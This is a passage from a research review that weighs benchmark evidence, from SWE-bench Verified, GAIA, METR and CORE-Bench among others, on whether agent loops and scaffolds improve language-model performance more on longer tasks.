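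This result fits poorly with the strong form of the claim. If the estimate of hours to days is right, these are long tasks, yet the loop added only 0.026 for Opus 5.5 because the model could already give most of the answer. The study is small and covers one kind of question. Sun and Peng also changed some scoring rules after reading the answers, although Sonnet 5's three configurations ranked in the same order without the changes. They point out that, compared with the single search, the agent covers more databases, searches repeatedly and reads full papers. The 0.163 gain for Sonnet 5 therefore doesn't measure the effect of looping alone.

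A larger test on scientific literature goes further in separating the two. *MuninAI* (2026) compares a model without tools, a model with retrieved text and a full agent on 199 questions from the LitQA2 benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, answered 38.7% without tools and 87.4% in the agent loop. Without outside network access, the agent still answered 66.3%. So outside access accounted for about 21 points of the gain, and the other 28 remained without it.

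The version with retrieved text scored only about 21%, well below the model with no tools. The agent beat it by 66 points with the network and 45 without, but comparing it with such a weak baseline overstates the loop's benefit. Better retrieval might have closed much of the gap.

The size of the gain also depended on how well a model could use the loop. Without tools, another open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, answered roughly 41% of the questions correctly, about the same as Qwen3.8-27B, but it gained only 16 points from the full agent. Neither a ceiling nor how long the questions take people can explain that difference, because both models had similar room to improve and answered the same questions. *MuninAI* reports that gpt-oss-20b gained about 8 points with the network off, which is not statistically significant.

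*Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026) keeps the loop and changes the tools, testing GPT-5 mini with two toolboxes. With the weaker toolbox, a ReAct loop beat plain prompting by only about 1 point on average across several kinds of task. Switching to the better toolbox in the same loop added 7.6 points on the hardest group of tasks, those that require outside actions. Comparing the improved agent only with a single call would not have shown that this gain came from the tools.

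### Scores with and without tools in 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 short-answer questions at the edge of expert knowledge. AI companies often publish scores on it with and without tools. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, released with the model, reports a score of 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, a gain of 5.5 points. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gained 7.9 points with tools, from 56.8% to 64.7%.

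In the Mythos Preview evaluation on *Humanity's Last Exam*, "with tools" means web search, page fetching and code execution, with up to 3 million tokens in total, according to the evaluation notes. The software compressed the model's context every 50,000 tokens so it could keep working. This setup is much closer to an agent loop than to a short exchange, so the gain of 5 to 8 points reflects the combined effect of the tools, the loop and a very large token budget.

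Mythos 5 missed 41% of the questions without tools, so a ceiling at 100% can't explain why the gain is so small. The practical ceiling may be lower, though, if some of the remaining questions are flawed or too hard for every current model. OpenAI's comparison table for GPT-6 Astra, reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% with tools and Claude Opus 5 at 63.6%. Anthropic's strongest models have therefore clustered around 64% or 65% with tools, while their scores without tools rose slowly. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, but the table has no scores without tools, so it doesn't show how much any of these models gained.

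These scores come without human completion times, so they can't show whether the gain is larger on questions that take an expert longer. They do show that difficulty alone does not produce a large gain. In *LiveBrowseComp*, which used a single scaffold, tools raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points on BrowseComp but only 5.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp questions require long searches for obscure facts, while the exam mostly tests expert knowledge and reasoning. The larger gain on BrowseComp could come from the length of the searches or the need for outside facts.

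Tools can still lower a model's score. *AgentHop* (2026) tested 19 models on multiple-choice questions about linked scientific papers, first from memory and then in an agent loop with seven tools. Three of the models did worse with the loop. Models that scored lower from memory tended to gain more, which makes sense if the tools supply what a model doesn't know. But some of that pattern comes from how the gain is calculated. It is the score with tools minus the score from memory, so a model that was unlucky in the memory test will appear to gain more.

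The gain from a loop also depends on whether the model it is compared with reasons before answering. *SciToolAgent-Evo* (2026) compares several methods on scientific questions at two difficulty levels, again without reporting how long the questions take humans. Direct answers were right 51.8% of the time at the first level and 45.2% at the second. When the model reasoned step by step first, accuracy rose to 85.5% and 71.4%. A Reflexion loop, which adds tools, feedback and further attempts, reached 86.4% and 68.8%.

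The loop scored 35 points higher than direct answers at the first level and 24 points higher at the second. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, it scored 1 point higher at the first level and 3 points lower at the second, and both differences are small enough to be noise. This is a good reason to be cautious about the 49-point gain for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on BrowseComp, where the version without tools had its reasoning switched off.

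## Fixed pipelines and agents on software bugs of known length

Software repair allows a closer test of the claim than web research does. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues from SWE-bench, includes an estimated repair time for each issue. Researchers have run the same models on it in both fixed pipelines and agent loops.

### How long the bugs are

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains where the time labels come from. The company hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 issues, with three developers on each. They estimated how long a developer would need to decide on a fix and write it, and they flagged vague descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI dropped every issue in which any reviewer found a serious flaw. It then kept as many long issues as it could and filled the remaining places at random.

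Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from an evaluation company, lists 194 bugs expected to take under 15 minutes, 261 between 15 minutes and an hour, 42 between one and four hours, and 3 over four hours. (OpenAI's announcement gives 196 for the shortest band.) So only 9% of the bugs should take more than an hour.

Long bugs are rare in this benchmark mainly because few passed the screening. About 22% of the 1,699 issues, or roughly 380, were estimated to take more than an hour. Only 45 of those (12%) passed, compared with nearly a third of all issues. The long bugs that remain are unusually well specified, so they may need less exploration than a typical long bug, and an agent loop may help less.

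The time labels are also rough. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that METR timed engineers on six of the bugs. The four labelled as under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. People who already know a project work faster, but some "short" bugs probably belong in a longer band. Bugs with longer labels did have larger fixes. The original fix changed an average of 5 lines in the shortest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour band.

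### One model, several configurations

Histories of SWE-bench tend to combine gains from better scaffolds with gains from better models. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a rise from under 2% to over 70% in roughly two years, but both scaffolds and models changed in that time. The gains are smaller when the model is held fixed. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs, the SWE-agent loop raised GPT-4's score from 2.7% to 18%. OpenAI reports that CodeR, the best GPT-4 scaffold of mid-2024, scored 28.3% on the same set.

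Some of these successes may overstate the agent's ability. SWE-agent with GPT-4 solved 12.5% of the full benchmark. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) cites a manual check of the successful patches, which found that 32.7% had the solution in the issue text or comments and 31.1% passed suspiciously weak tests. Excluding these patches lowered the score to 4.0%. Brand and Denain don't regard the leaked solutions as a defect, since people who report real bugs often suggest a fix. A fix in the issue text would also help a single call, so it's unclear how much of the loop gain would remain without the leaked solutions.

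In 2024, the fixed pipeline Agentless overtook agent loops, even though it never revises a patch. OpenAI tested several open-source scaffolds with GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, and Agentless scored highest, at 33.2%. Brand and Denain report 23% for the same model in SWE-agent.

It does get many attempts. In the usual set-up, the model writes 40 patches and 40 tests for every bug. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, a report on a bug-fixing model, explain how their version picks a winner. A program throws out any test that passes on the unrepaired code, because it doesn't reproduce the bug. It runs each patch against each remaining test, and gives patch i the score

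S_i = Σ_j FP(i,j) / Σ_j F(j) + Σ_j PP(i,j) / Σ_j P(j)

F(j) is the number of checks in test file j that fail before the repair, and P(j) is the number that pass. FP(i,j) is the number of failing checks that pass after patch i, and PP(i,j) is the number of passing checks that still pass. A patch that fixes 40 of 50 failing checks and preserves 190 of 200 passing ones scores 0.80 + 0.95 = 1.75. The program submits the patch with the highest score.

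Kimi-Dev's fixed pipeline solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test per bug, and 60.4% with 40 of each. After further training on about 5,000 recorded agent runs, the model solved 48.6% in an agent loop with a single attempt. The extra training means these are not quite the same model, but the loop and the pipeline did about equally well with one attempt each. The pipeline's 12-point lead came from sampling more patches. This resembles the HumanEval result, in which plain retries did as well as an elaborate debugging loop.

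Since then, the standard set-up has become a loop again, but a very simple one. The default view on the SWE-bench website shows results for models run in mini-SWE-agent, and Vals AI uses the same agent for nearly all of the 88 entries in its ranking. A minimal loop is a useful baseline because it gives the model little help, and it isn't necessarily weak. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the bugs when run in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% when run in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

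### Does the gap widen on longer bugs?

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research team, comes closest to answering this. It tests nine models in adapted versions of Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands (another open-source agent loop) and breaks down the results by estimated repair time. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified bugs solved, with the two longest time bands combined.

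| Model and configuration | Under 15 minutes (194 bugs) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261) | Over 1 hour (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models, pipeline | 57.4 | 31.8 | 5.4 |
| Average of nine models, SWE-agent | 26.9 | 16.5 | 3.2 |
| Average of nine models, OpenHands | 34.9 | 20.1 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pipeline | 61.9 | 34.1 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands | 49.0 | 36.0 | 13.3 |
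| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pipeline | 64.4 | 35.6 | 11.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands | 71.6 | 44.8 | 11.1 |

On average, OpenHands trailed the pipeline by 22.5 points on the shortest bugs, 11.7 in the middle band and 0.2 on the longest. The gap narrows partly because of a floor effect, since neither configuration solved many of the longest bugs. But it also shrinks in log-odds, from 0.92 to 0.62 to 0.05, which at first sight suggests that the loop performs relatively better on long bugs.

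A more mundane explanation is that many of these models were bad at operating a loop. DeepSeek-R1 solved 42.2% of the bugs in the pipeline and 2.0% in SWE-agent. Brand and Denain found in their own runs that some models often failed to call the tools correctly, which ended the attempt. They measured 33% for a later version of R1, while its developer reported 57.6% with Agentless. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that scores improved significantly after a February 2026 upgrade to the scaffold, environments and token limits, so loop scores from 2025 probably understate what the models could do.

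Like random crashes, these failures can make a log-odds gap shrink with length on their own. If OpenHands had 39% fewer successes than the pipeline in every band, as it did on the shortest bugs, it would solve 19.3% in the middle band, close to the actual 20.1%. On the longest bugs it would solve 3.3%, or about 13 successes in 405 attempts, compared with the actual 21. That leaves eight extra successes, all on the same 45 bugs, as evidence that loops are better suited to long bugs.

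Of the 18 pairings of a model with a loop, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenHands is the most favourable to the idea that loops help more on longer tasks. OpenHands lowered the model's score by 13 points on the shortest bugs, but raised it by 2 points in the middle band (94 bugs solved instead of 89) and by 7 points on the longest (six instead of three). Such a reversal would be strong evidence, but neither gain is distinguishable from zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the nine models at using OpenHands, gained 7 points on the shortest bugs, 9 in the middle band and nothing on the longest.

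Better data come from the benchmark's other 1,632 bugs, which are in seven languages such as Java, Go and Rust. Estimates for 608 of them exceed an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, added up across the seven languages, were:

| Estimated repair time | Bugs | Pipeline | OpenHands | Gain in points | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 374 | 11.8% | 16.3% | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 650 | 4.5% | 10.9% | 6.5 | 1.0 |
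| Over 1 hour | 608 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The log-odds gain grows with length here, as the claim predicts, although the gain in points rises and then falls. This is the most favorable result for the claim in the benchmark, but it is fragile because the last row compares only 19 successes with 5. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the log-odds gain rose from 0.4 to 0.8 and then fell to 0.6. Across all nine models, the pipeline solved more of the shortest bugs than the agent did (345 against 277), about as many in the middle band (230 against 224) and slightly fewer of the longest (56 against 63).

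The mix of languages also changes with task length. JavaScript accounts for 40% of the bugs over an hour and 3% of those under 15 minutes. The pipeline was originally designed for Python, and for some TypeScript projects the list of files was too long for the model to read, so the pipeline failed before it reached the bug. Breaking on unfamiliar projects is a real disadvantage of a rigid design, but task length doesn't cause it.

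Both approaches were also restricted. The adapted pipeline omits the stage that tests and ranks patches, because that stage is hard to build for seven languages. The loops had to stop after 50 rounds, which probably limited them most on long bugs.

In *Multi-SWE-bench*, the pipeline also chose the right files more often than OpenHands but wrote worse edits, most noticeably with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The loop's advantage with this model therefore seems to come from writing the repair, where the model can run the code and correct its mistakes. A year earlier, when Claude 3 Opus worked on SWE-bench, most of the loop's advantage could have come from finding the right code.

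### Low and high elicitation

A 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues, which forecasts the abilities of AI agents, shows a much larger gap. It distinguishes between low and high elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance out of a model. As Starace reports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high.

These 29 points reflect a difference in elicitation effort and shouldn't be read as the gain from a loop, because even an agent with a poor scaffold uses one. Without a loop, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 42.4% in the *Multi-SWE-bench* pipeline and 50.8% in a pipeline with 40 patches, according to a comparison by Yang, Wang and colleagues. Both scores are well above the low-elicitation score. The high-elicitation score is 11 points above the better pipeline's, and better prompts, better tools or a choice among several attempts could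 account for some or all of that difference.

### Models trained in loops

Developers now train many models inside agent loops, which changes what a comparison with a pipeline measures. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Moonshot AI, 2025) gives SWE-bench Verified scores for six models, each run in a pipeline and in an agent loop. In these runs, the pipeline wrote one patch and no tests, and the loop had one attempt.

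| Model | Pipeline | Agent loop | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2% | 72.7% | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 53.0% | 72.5% | 19.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 65.8% | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 54.6% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 36.6% | 38.8% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.4% | 34.4% | −5.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 are 11 points apart in the pipeline and 38 points apart in the loop. The bugs are the same, so their length can't explain why one model gains 22 points in the loop and another loses 5. Training is a likely reason. Moonshot built its training system for K2 to handle long tasks with many rounds of tool use. Yang, Wang and colleagues note that models without suitable preparation often misuse tools or get stuck repeating the same actions.

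The exact gains are somewhat uncertain. Anthropic measured the two Claude loop scores with its own scaffold, while Moonshot ran the pipeline. Moonshot also turned off extended reasoning in its own runs, and a model that reasons at length might need the loop less, as with the scientific questions in *SciToolAgent-Evo*. A model trained mostly in loops may also underperform in a pipeline with unfamiliar prompts, which would inflate the gain.

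Skills learned in a fixed pipeline can carry over to an agent loop. Kimi-Dev first learned to find files, write patches and write tests as separate pipeline exercises, and training on a fairly small set of agent runs then made it competent in a loop. A model that scores well in a loop may therefore have learned its repair skills in a pipeline.

The K2 results aren't broken down by time band, but they show that the average loop gain became large for some models in 2025, on a benchmark where 91% of the bugs are estimated to take under an hour. The strong form of the claim fits this only if nearly all of the gain fell on the longer bugs. A gain of 20 points over 500 bugs is 100 extra bugs solved, and only 45 bugs are estimated at over an hour. Even if the loop solved all 45 and the pipeline none, the other 55 would have to come from bugs under an hour, though they could all be in the 15-minute-to-an-hour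 band.

### A worn-out benchmark

By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on the benchmark. Opus 5 solved 98% of the bugs under 15 minutes, 97% of those between 15 minutes and an hour, 90% of those between one and four hours, and all three of the longest. GPT-5, from 2025, had solved 84%, 65% and 26% of the first three groups, and one of the three longest bugs.

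Scores this high bring back the ceiling effect. The loop's gain in percentage points is then almost equal to the failure rate without the loop, which is usually higher on long bugs. A new comparison on these 500 bugs would therefore probably show a larger percentage-point gain on long bugs, supporting the claim that loops help more on longer tasks, but it would do little to explain why.

The high scores are also hard to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 bugs that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found that 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 bugs, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that scores 97% must pass the tests for most of them. The original repairs may have been in its training data, since half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier and nearly half come from the popular web framework Django. A model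 that has memorized a repair doesn't need a long search or a loop, however long the bug would take a person to fix.

Recent pipeline scores are hard to find. LLM Stats' *SWE-bench Verified (Agentless)* ranking lists one model, Kimi K2, at 51.8%. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench AgentLess Repair* has January 2026 results for four base models, meaning models not yet trained to act as assistants or agents. MiMo-V2-Flash Base scored highest, at 30.8%. Pipelines remain convenient for testing base models, but these scores have no matching agent runs.

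Public records would make a better analysis fairly easy. OpenAI released its time estimates for individual issues, and the *SWE-bench Verified* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows which agents solved which bugs. A researcher could run a model used by one of those agents through Agentless, match the results bug by bug and apply the interaction test. The leaderboard on SWE-bench's site is less suitable as the only source, because it mixes simple loops, retrieval systems and systems that choose among several attempts, often with different models.

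With only 45 long bugs, the comparison could still miss a sizable difference. If the two configurations have different outcomes on 30% of bugs, the gains on bugs over an hour and bugs under 15 minutes would have to differ by about 18 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. With the 374 short and 608 long bugs in the other seven languages, the threshold would be about 7 points.

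## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Most scaffold experiments compare one agent loop with another, so they don't measure loop gain and are only indirect evidence about the claim. They can show whether a better loop matters more on longer tasks, and how much a measured loop gain might depend on the researcher's choice of loop. Results on the second question look contradictory, because a new scaffold barely changes a model's score in some experiments and nearly doubles it in others.

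### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace ran five models on GAIA's two easier levels and registered the predictions before collecting data. Each model attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 Level 2 questions three times in each of three scaffolds. ReAct is the plain loop. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model acts as a planner that lists the next steps, an actor that carries them out with tools, and a rater that accepts the answer or sends the work back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a single plan without tools and then follows it in a loop.

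Starace predicted that Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1, because splitting up a task should help when the task is hard. Differences in the table are in percentage points, and runs that ended in a software error count as failures.

| Model | Best minus worst scaffold, Level 1 / Level 2 | Planner-Actor-Rater minus ReAct, Level 1 / Level 2 | Planner-Actor-Rater minus planner-then-executor, Level 1 / Level 2 |
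|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 / 20 | 0 / 11 | 23 / 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 / 10 | 7 / 10 | 0 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 / 14 | −7 / 14 | 6 / 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 / 17 | 4 / 6 | −1 / −11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 / 6 | 3 / 2 | −1 / −4 |

Averaged over the five models, Planner-Actor-Rater led ReAct by 1.5 points at Level 1 and 8.4 at Level 2, much as predicted, but most of the increase came from Opus and Haiku. With Gemini, the lead was 0.29 in log-odds at both levels, and with GPT-5.5 it shrank. Neither of these leads was distinguishable from zero at Level 2. Starace concludes that the prediction holds at Level 2 only for the Claude family.

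Software errors make the Claude results uncertain. Anthropic's interface sometimes returned an undocumented error code when a page request failed, which ended the run. This spoiled 314 runs, all by Claude models in the two structured scaffolds. ReAct used a different browsing tool and was unaffected. Opus got 180 of its 258 Level 2 attempts right with Planner-Actor-Rater and 144 with ReAct, a gap of 14 points. Starace's largest figure, 28 points, excludes the spoiled attempts, which raises Planner-Actor-Rater to 84% against ReAct's 56%. The excluded runs were probably harder than average, because the error occurred when the software had trimmed earlier pages from a long context. The true gap is therefore probably between 14 and 28 points.

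Unequal tools are a bigger problem. Both structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, while ReAct had no editor and an interactive browser instead of the search tool. Every comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop's structure with the effect of its tools. Only the last column of the table avoids this, because it compares the two structured scaffolds, which had the same tools. It shows no sign that checking and revising helps more at the harder level. Planner-Actor-Rater's lead over a single fixed plan grew by about 2 points for Sonnet and shrank for the other four models.

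The results after tool errors give more support for using a rater. When a tool call failed partway through a Level 2 attempt, the model still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. The different tools may again partly explain these differences, since a failed click and a failed search are not equally easy to recover from.

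Starace also turned off reasoning for every model to reduce costs, although the registered plan was to leave it on. With reasoning on, the models might have done much of the planning without the structured scaffolds, which would then have added less.

Even without these flaws, the experiment would provide little evidence about the effect of task length, because the average human times for GAIA's two easier levels differ by less than four minutes.

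### Claude Code and Codex on tasks with human times

The most direct evidence on task length comes from METR. In February 2026, it compared Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, with its own general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe, on tasks from its time horizon suite that have human completion times.

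METR developed Triframe for reasoning models. Before every action, an adviser suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions in parallel, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then takes only the top-rated action. Codex is closer to ReAct, with a simple loop but a more sophisticated file editor. Claude Code also uses a simple main loop, but the model can start helper agents to search the code or plan the next steps. The prompts in both commercial scaffolds are much longer than METR's and include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

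METR estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random resamples of the results and recalculating the time horizon for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been somewhat better, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

Token limits could have lowered the commercial scaffolds' scores. Opus had 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million, and Opus's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the limit. METR repeated the Opus measurement in Claude Code with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

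The transcripts of long tasks suggest another reason why the commercial scaffolds had no advantage. People normally use them interactively and check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it instead of starting again. On a task that allowed a limited number of queries, Opus several times used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the results. METR gives these as examples, without counting how often its own scaffolds fail in the same ways.

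Two scaffolds with the same horizon can still have different success rates at other task lengths. If one did better on short tasks and worse on long ones, their success curves could cross at 50% and give the same horizon. The result also doesn't rule out moderate effects. With the slope from the earlier worked example, a scaffold that doubled a model's horizon would raise its success rate by at most 15 points, on tasks near the horizon, and by less on all others. But to-do lists and helper agents are meant for long tasks, and if they made a large difference there, Claude Code should have had a longer horizon than a bare ReAct loop, which it did not.

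### Longer chains of computer tasks

*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks of increasing length for agents that operate a desktop computer. To make each task, an AI system carried out a chain of simple subtasks, each starting where the last one ended, and then summarised the chain as one instruction. A Level 1 task takes about 5 steps on average, and a Level 6 task about 45.

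The "bare" models in this experiment already work in a loop. At each step, the model gets a screenshot, the task and its earlier reasoning, and writes code for the next click or keystroke. The fuller scaffold, Agent S3, adds explicit planning and checks on intermediate steps. Xie and colleagues report that S3 roughly doubled the weaker models' success at Level 1, which implies that bare GPT-4.1 scored about 18% there. It solved nothing beyond Level 3.

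| Level | Bare GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with S3 | Gain in points | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 18% | 36% | about 18 | about 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 14 | undefined |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 10 | undefined |
| 6 | 0% | 10% | 10 | undefined |

S3 scored 18% at Level 2 and 14% at Level 3, so the gain was at most 18 and 14 percentage points. The better scaffold therefore adds fewer percentage points as tasks get longer, even though the ratio between the scores rises from two to infinity.

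Neither trend is strong evidence, because each level has only 50 tasks. A model that solves none of 50 could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, so the true ratio at Level 6 could be below two. The log-odds gain is about 0.9 at Level 1, and at Level 6 it could be 0.6 or several times that.

The scoring, done by an AI verifier, adds more doubt. Xie and colleagues tested the verifier on successful runs that they had altered to narrowly miss the goal, for example by saving a file in the wrong folder, and it passed 12% of them. This matters because the measured success rate is only 10%. The errors probably favour S3, because an agent that gets further through a long task is more likely to end in a near miss.

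The levels measure length in steps rather than human completion time, and tasks at higher levels also use more applications, with the average rising from 1.2 at Level 1 to 3.3 at Level 6. With S3, the stronger GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 62% to 14% over the same range, so better scaffolding did not stop success from declining on long chains.

### Coding scaffolds change cost more than success

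Recent comparisons on coding tasks find that changing the scaffold has small effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 software issues in three scaffolds. The minimal mini-SWE-agent stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode have no such limit and add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

Dan and colleagues attribute 31.7% of the variance in outcomes to differences between tasks, 2.65% to differences between models, and 0.29% to differences between scaffolds. Another 0.36% comes from particular pairings of model and scaffold, and the remaining 65% is variation between runs on the same task.

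A 0.3% share of the variance can still reflect a real difference, because single pass-or-fail results are very noisy. The nine combinations succeeded about 94% of the time on average, so the total variance is roughly 0.94 × 0.06 ≈ 0.056. The scaffold accounts for about 0.00016 of that. The square root is 0.013, so a typical scaffold differs from the average by about 1.3 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 3.9 points for a typical model.

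The effect was also uneven. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling, which did badly in Pi. The gaps are wider on the benchmark's 51 "Hard" tasks, as a comparison with the other 591 shows:

| Model, better and worse scaffold | Gap on other tasks, points | Gap on Hard tasks, points | Gap on other tasks, log-odds | Gap on Hard tasks, log-odds |
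|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, Pi and mini-SWE-agent | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode and Pi | 1.2 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Inkling, OpenCode and Pi | 6.3 | 21.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The choice of scaffold matters several times more on the Hard tasks when measured in percentage points, but about equally on both sets when measured in log-odds. This looks like the ceiling effect from the worked example, since the models solve nearly all of the ordinary tasks in any scaffold. The counts are small, and Kimi K3's whole gap on the Hard set is four tasks. Hard tasks are not necessarily long. Dan and colleagues chose them because at least two of five model families failed them, and there are no human completion times to show how long they are.

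The scaffold changed how many tokens some models used per solved task. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent, although it solved slightly more tasks with mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with every scaffold.

The run records also give some evidence about why loops help. Among runs of similar length in the same scaffold and programming language, those that included a test after the last edit had roughly double the odds of success, for all three models. This fits the view that feedback matters in software repair but doesn't prove it, because a model may be more likely to run a final test when it already has a good solution.

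Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, also found that the scaffold affected token use more than success. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source scaffolds. For the same model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

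Each scaffold had its own typical failures, which were the same for both models. OpenHands runs tended to fail at verification or reach the turn limit, while OpenCode runs tended to idle or run out of time. Turn and time limits are more likely to stop a long task than a short one, so a scaffold could look poorly suited to long tasks just because of its settings. The pass rates combine all 50 tasks, so they don't show whether this happened.

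### Where the scaffold nearly doubled the score

In CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce particular results from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold built for the benchmark, and 78% in Claude Code. The Claude Code evaluation cost $87, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page, about half the $169 listed for CORE-Agent under *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The team then corrected grading errors, which raised the Claude Code score to 95%. Comparing 95% with 42% would exaggerate the scaffold's effect, because the lower score predates the corrections.

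With the switch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47%, but Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then found errors in 15 of the benchmark's tasks and shortcuts in 20. They removed, repaired and added tasks to make a new version with 39. The table compares CORE-Agent with the scaffold from each model's developer (Claude Code for the Opus models and Codex for GPT-5.4).

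| Model and benchmark version | CORE-Agent | Developer's scaffold | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, original tasks and grading | 42% | 78% | 36 |
| Opus 4.5, corrected version | 82% | 90% | 8 |
| Opus 4.6, corrected version | 100% | 92% | −8 |
| GPT-5.4, corrected version | 51% | 95% | 44 |

Opus 4.5's 36-point gap between Claude Code and CORE-Agent shrank to three tasks. Even that difference may not come from the scaffold, since the model reasoned at length in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent by three tasks. In one of them, Claude Code had computed the right value but hit the 45-minute limit before submitting it.

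GPT-5.4's gap is far too large to be chance, and reasoning effort was the same in both scaffolds. Nadgir and colleagues traced much of the gap to how the model worked. It read its answer from a figure in 56% of CORE-Agent runs and 1% of Codex runs. Across all the models, reading a figure worked 93% of the time after the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the model had given up on the code. Fixing the original code succeeded in 95% of cases, and rewriting it from scratch in 68%. Harder tasks may prompt more rewrites, but the difference was similar on papers where both approaches occurred.

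A broken set-up can look like a large scaffold effect for one model and no effect for another. In one CORE-Agent run, the links to a paper's data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 encountered a similar fault on the same paper, repaired the links and got the right answer.

CORE-Bench has no data on how long its tasks take people, and it includes only papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes. Reproducing a paper can still take a person hours. In a separate experiment by Nadgir and colleagues with 20 other papers, five of 25 attempts without AI help reached a three-hour limit. If CORE-Bench tasks are similar, they take far longer than GAIA questions, which might suggest that scaffolds matter more on long work. But task length can't explain why the effect of changing the scaffold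 ranged from −8 to 44 points across the three models on the corrected version, because all three attempted the same 39 tasks.

### The leaderboard analysis

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for scaffold effects across many benchmarks, using accuracy and cost records for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They also fitted a regression that predicts accuracy, in log-odds, from the benchmark and the price of the run. Adding the scaffold to this regression explained more of the remaining variation than adding the model did.

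This is nearly the reverse of Dan and colleagues' result, in which models accounted for nine times as much variance as scaffolds. Dan and colleagues ran every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Gundlach and colleagues used existing records, in which most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so they could not fully separate a scaffold's effect from its benchmark's. Their regression also holds price constant. Stronger models often cost more per token, so the regression may attribute part of the difference between models to price.

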